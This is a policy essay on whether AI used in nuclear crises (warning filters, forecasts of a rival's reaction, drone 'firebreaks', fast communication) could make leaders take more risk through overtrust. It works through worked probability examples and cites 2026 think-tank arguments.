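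Which of these two kinds a step belongs to depends partly on what the leader believes, and AI could have its largest effect by changing that belief. Making an obviously dangerous step somewhat safer might change very little, but a system that convinced a leader the step was now routine could remove the fear that had been holding the leader back, whether or not the system was right.

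## What follows for leaders who trust AI to contain a confrontation?

An AI system is most likely to make leaders bolder if they notice it, feel safer because of it, want something that only danger has kept them from taking, and are free to take it. These are Hedlund's four conditions for risk compensation, applied to a head of government. Based on these conditions, the table lists the predicted offset for four things AI might do in a crisis. Nobody has measured the actual offset for any of them.

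| Use of AI | Would leaders notice it and feel safer? | Could they gain by exploiting it? | What could stop them? | Predicted offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking missile warnings | Rarely | A little, by putting forces on alert sooner | Very little | Small |
| Forecasting a rival's reaction | Yes, whenever they consider a bold step | A lot | Very little | Large |
| Limiting what automated forces may do | Commanders more than leaders | Somewhat, by sending more of these forces | The limits, but only for the forces they cover | Small to moderate |
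| Speeding up communication between rivals | Yes, if the rival answers | Somewhat, by taking risks and explaining later | A rival who doesn't answer | Small now, moderate if it becomes reliable |

The four differ little in their freedom to act. Gentzel (2023), in *Countering Competitive Risk Compensation*, the CSIS article that applies road safety research to nuclear strategy, points out that tight controls rarely bind state leaders because international institutions are weak. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* adds that authoritarian leaders are freer to let their biases affect their actions.

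### Checking missile warnings

Most filtering of false alarms happens before a leader hears anything, so leaders will seldom change their behavior because of it. They might still take more risks during a crisis. A government that fears a false alarm may hesitate to put its missiles on alert, and a better filter would reduce that fear. But such alerts are rare, so the added risk should offset only a small part of the filter's benefit.

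Overtrust is a bigger problem here. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. According to the Irregular Warfare Center, he did so because he understood how the system worked and knew it could fail. An officer would find it much harder to overrule an AI model that put the chance of a launch at 94% if nobody could reconstruct its reasoning.

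The 94% could also be badly wrong, because there has never been a nuclear missile attack for the model to learn from. Suppose engineers trained it on simulations in which half of all alarms were attacks. If its scores are accurate for those simulations, the readings it scores at 94% are about 16 times as likely in an attack as in a false alarm (0.94 divided by 0.06). If only 1 in 1,000 alarms outside the simulations is an attack, the true chance that an alarm with this score is an attack is about 1.5%.

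### Forecasting a rival's reaction

Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American research institute, wants the US military to use AI to predict how an adversary would respond to an attack. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, imagines the United States destroying a Chinese naval base on the island of Hainan with conventional weapons. Using invented numbers, he supposes that a model estimates a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on the base in Guam, and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii.

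This example meets all four conditions. Leaders would see the forecast while deciding what to do, and nobody could easily stop them from acting on it. Peters also says that planners may find such strikes appealing but would rightly worry about provoking nuclear retaliation. Because of that worry, they have caution that the forecast could reduce.

A forecast can only change which steps leaders take; unlike better brakes, it doesn't make any step safer. Suppose a leader will accept up to a 10% chance of nuclear war to prevail, as in the bargaining examples. The danger of a strike is equally likely to be low or high, and without a forecast the leader knows only the average. An accurate forecast shows which it is.

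| Possible danger of a strike | Average | Choice without a forecast | Chance of war | Choice with a forecast | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% or 20% | 12% | Hold back | 0% | Strike only if it is 4% | 2% |
| 2% or 14% | 8% | Strike | 8% | Strike only if it is 2% | 1% |

The forecast makes war more likely if fear was holding the leader back, and much less likely if the leader would have struck anyway. If leaders are usually as cautious as Reiter thinks, the first case will be more common, and even accurate forecasts will tend to make leaders bolder.

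Leaders may also ignore forecasts they dislike. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that political leaders are too confident in their own judgement to follow an AI that contradicts it. A leader who accepted only encouraging forecasts would strike whether the danger turned out to be 4% or 14%. The forecast would then add danger at 4% and remove none at 14%.

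A government could check for this by having leaders write down their planned response before they see each forecast. If the forecasts nearly always moved leaders towards bolder steps, either the leaders had been overestimating the danger or they were listening selectively. Comparing the forecasts they followed with those they dismissed would help to show which.

### Limiting automated forces and speeding up communication

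The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* suggests that nuclear-armed states hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation. A firebreak might, for example, stop a swarm of drones from attacking anything near a rival's nuclear missiles, whatever the drones' software recommended. This limit holds however boldly a commander wants to use the drones, so risk compensation can't cancel out the protection.

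Leaders could still respond by sending more drones or sending them closer. A rival might respond too. Gentzel warns that a clear threshold can encourage an adversary to go right up to it. If a rival learned that the drones never fire within 20 kilometres of a nuclear base, it could put other forces inside that circle. The limit might also fail. An article in War on the Rocks about automating nuclear command notes that automated trading contributed to the 2010 "flash crash", which wiped out hundreds of billions of dollars in minutes, and warns that hackers could try to start a war.

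AI could speed up communication by translating messages and drafting replies, but, as with hotlines, this helps only if the rival answers. If this communication became reliable, leaders might send ships closer to a rival's coast because they expected they could explain any incident. However, communication can also give leaders less reason to take risks. Gentzel notes that leaders who expect to lose from the status quo, and deeply mistrust the other side, are far more likely to escalate. A believable message that they will not lose may therefore make them more careful.

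The effect could be different over several crises, which a study of one crisis would not show. A quick private channel can help a leader back down without humiliation, which makes the present crisis safer. But the CSIS article warns that such exits may embolden later leaders, who expect to escape the consequences of similar mistakes.

### Real safety and believed safety

Taking more risk behind a system that doesn't work is worse than doing so behind one that does. Vrolix describes a model by the researcher Klebelsberg that makes a similar distinction for roads. Traffic becomes safer when real safety improves more than drivers' feeling of safety, and more dangerous when the feeling grows faster than the reality. The offset formula can express the same idea. Suppose a system really cuts the danger of each confrontation by a fraction s, but leaders believe it cuts the danger by b. If they take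 more risk until a confrontation feels as dangerous as it used to, the true danger becomes

(1 − s) / (1 − b)

times what it was. With this full response, leaders end up safer only if the system is better than they think. The table assumes that leaders believe the system halves the danger, and also shows what happens if they respond less.

| Real reduction in danger | Danger if leaders don't respond | If they take 50% more risk | If they take twice the risk |
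|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% of the old level | 75% | 100% |
| 25% | 75% | 113% | 150% |
| None | 100% | 150% | 200% |

If the system works as well as leaders believe, they would lose the whole benefit only if they doubled their risk-taking. If it works half as well as they believe, they would lose the whole benefit by taking a third more risk.

Leaders who wrongly believe AI can contain a confrontation also do worse by their own standards. In Powell's model of missile defence, the state takes more risk because the disputes it wins are worth it. A leader whose system doesn't work may take on far more risk than winning is worth. For example, ten rounds of confrontation that seem to carry about a 10% risk of war in total could actually carry 18.3%.

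Misplaced trust in a warning system might help in one case, by stopping a government that fears a surprise attack from giving in to the temptation to strike first. But the government would then be relying on a poor system to recognise a real attack, and might trust it just as much when it raised a false alarm.

### What people argued in 2026

Matthew Calabria makes the clearest claim that AI could make leaders bolder. In *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit* (2026), he writes that overconfidence fed by AI "could also encourage risk-taking", including a first strike to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons. He warns that leaders will think those weapons are more vulnerable than they are. His warning concerns false confidence in winning rather than in keeping a confrontation contained, though a leader could have both.

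Calabria also argues that better AI might not solve the problem, because a system that makes fewer routine errors can mislead people more convincingly. Drivers may come to overtrust partial automation for a similar reason. He cites the growing use of AI in nuclear command systems, for handling information and for cybersecurity, as evidence that leaders will increasingly rely on it. That supports his claim about adoption, but doesn't show that leaders who use these systems take more risk.

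The AI Frontiers essay makes a similar claim about confidence in winning. It suggests that a leader who believed their military AI was 85% better than an enemy's "might feel invincible". Its main evidence comes from before the First World War, when many leaders thought that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker. These technologies actually helped the defender, but the mistaken belief helped to drive the rush to war. This is good evidence that misjudging a new technology can make leaders bolder, but railways and artillery were not safeguards.

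Peters does not say whether forecasts would make leaders bolder or more cautious. He argues that if AI can predict an adversary's response better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it. He wants the forecast to be only one input, with people making every decision. But he gives no evidence that AI can make such predictions well, and there are very few past cases to test them against. He also overlooks that an accurate forecast could make war more likely by persuading a cautious leader to act.

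Slovic and Lin stress human blind spots that would remain even if AI supplied accurate information. They describe an experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults considered a hypothetical ground war with Iran that the United States could win. A nuclear strike on a city would end the war sooner and prevent further American troop deaths. When the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6% preferred it to continuing the ground war, compared with 27.6% when it would kill 2 million. Slovic and Lin attribute this small difference to psychic numbing, in which people's feelings fail to keep pace with the number of victims.

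When the participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the deadlier one fell to 5.1%, but 40% now chose one of the two, mostly the smaller one. The larger strike seems to have made killing 100,000 people look moderate.

This matters for Peters's proposal because he also wants AI to estimate which nuclear options would be most likely to end a war and which would be most likely to bring a full nuclear response. Such estimates could make a limited strike more appealing even if they were all correct. However, the experiment involved members of the public and no AI, and it did not test whether a safeguard made anyone bolder. Some of the increase may have come from asking people the same question twice.

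In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their 2024 assessment of AI in nuclear systems and report that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on planning, intelligence, operations and office work. China may have similar priorities. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. So if AI makes leaders bolder, it will probably do so first through planning for conventional operations, which could still grow into nuclear crises.

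Scharre and Depp call the 2024 agreement between China and the United States to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons a valuable first step. The Arms Control Association wants the major nuclear powers to make a formal commitment of this kind. Such commitments could prevent a machine from starting a war by itself, but they do not prevent risk compensation, because the person in charge may still become bolder.

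Calabria and AI Frontiers both expect AI to encourage boldness in some circumstances, but their arguments rest on overconfidence in general, and Whyte's simulations found no sign that an AI aid emboldened anyone. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that AI's effect on stability may change as people gain knowledge and experience. Experience could make leaders either more careful with a system or more likely to overtrust it.

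### Safeguards that are hard to exploit

Gentzel quotes the claim from game theory that the risk of inadvertent escalation does not depend on technology or on how states command their forces. He rejects the conclusion that reducing the risk is hopeless and looks for safeguards that leaders would find hard to exploit.

One proposal is to use safeguards that rivals cannot see. A state might have a secret plan for calming a crisis, which its rival could not use to extract concessions. In the earlier example of an AI system that halves the danger of a dispute, the danger falls only to about 85% of its old level if both sides become 30% bolder in response. If neither side knows about the system, the danger falls to 50%.

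However, Gentzel warns that rivals who know a state keeps secrets may become afraid and prepare for threats that do not exist. In this example, suspicion would have to raise the danger by about 70% before secrecy became the worse choice. Some safeguards, such as a communication channel or a limit on drones meant to reassure a rival, also work only if the rival knows about them. In The Latecomer, Gentzel and Southey suggest that AI could help states hide their nuclear forces so well that they would need fewer weapons. But a government that feared its rival could outsmart the system might build more weapons instead.

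Hiding a safeguard from a rival also doesn't stop the state's own leader from becoming bolder. To prevent that, officials would have to hide it from the leader too, which is hard to defend in a democracy and dangerous if the leader's plans depend on knowing what the forces can do. A better option is a safeguard that everyone knows about but leaders seldom consider. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed country to conduct new reviews that take account of AI. A government could announce such a review but keep the weaknesses it found secret. Preventing an unauthorised launch would give leaders little to exploit, and Gentzel thinks risk compensation is easiest to prevent inside a state's own command system.

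Another proposal is to protect people whom leaders leave out of their calculations. The Latecomer essay goes beyond smaller warheads and suggests using precise conventional weapons, which would spare civilians while keeping the risk high for decision-makers and the things they value.

Using smaller weapons could save many lives even if it made war more likely. Suppose a war with large weapons has a 1% chance of happening and would kill 100 million people, so expected deaths are 1 million. If a war with smaller weapons would kill 1 million people but be ten times as likely, expected deaths fall to 100,000. The greater likelihood of war offsets only about 9% of the lives that smaller weapons would otherwise save. But if one in ten of these smaller wars grew into a war with large weapons, expected deaths would be about 1.1 million, slightly more than with large weapons alone.

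Mistrust makes that kind of growth more likely. A rival may see precise weapons aimed at its leaders or missiles as preparation for a surprise attack, and feel pressure to use its own weapons before it loses them. The essay mentions the possible compromise of aiming at conventional forces and war industries instead of leaders or nuclear weapons. That would reduce the pressure, but leaders could then continue a limited nuclear war without being in direct danger. The proposal therefore seems safest when a state can protect civilians without gaining a better way to attack first.

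Gentzel's most direct proposal is to settle the dispute, because leaders have no reason to exploit a safeguard if there is nothing left to win. Even a partial settlement could help. In the bargaining examples, a settlement that reduced the value of winning from 10 to 5 would cut the largest risk of war the state would accept from 10% to about 5%.

Such disputes are often the hardest to settle because neither side trusts the other. Gentzel warns that if one government seems more desperate to reduce the danger, its rival may demand concessions. He suggests offering cooperation while staying ready to compete if the other side refuses. The Reagan administration did this when it sought mutual disarmament with the Soviet Union but showed that it could continue the arms race. Even this approach carried a risk, because Reagan's early talk of an "evil empire" added to Soviet fears of a surprise attack.

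Independent institutions could check whether each side was keeping an agreement, since rivals have good reason to doubt each other's claims. But inspections can endanger a state whose small nuclear arsenal may depend on secrecy to survive an attack. If rivals can't reach a settlement, Gentzel suggests steering the rivalry towards something less dangerous, such as economic competition. That would give leaders fewer reasons to test how far an AI system could protect them.
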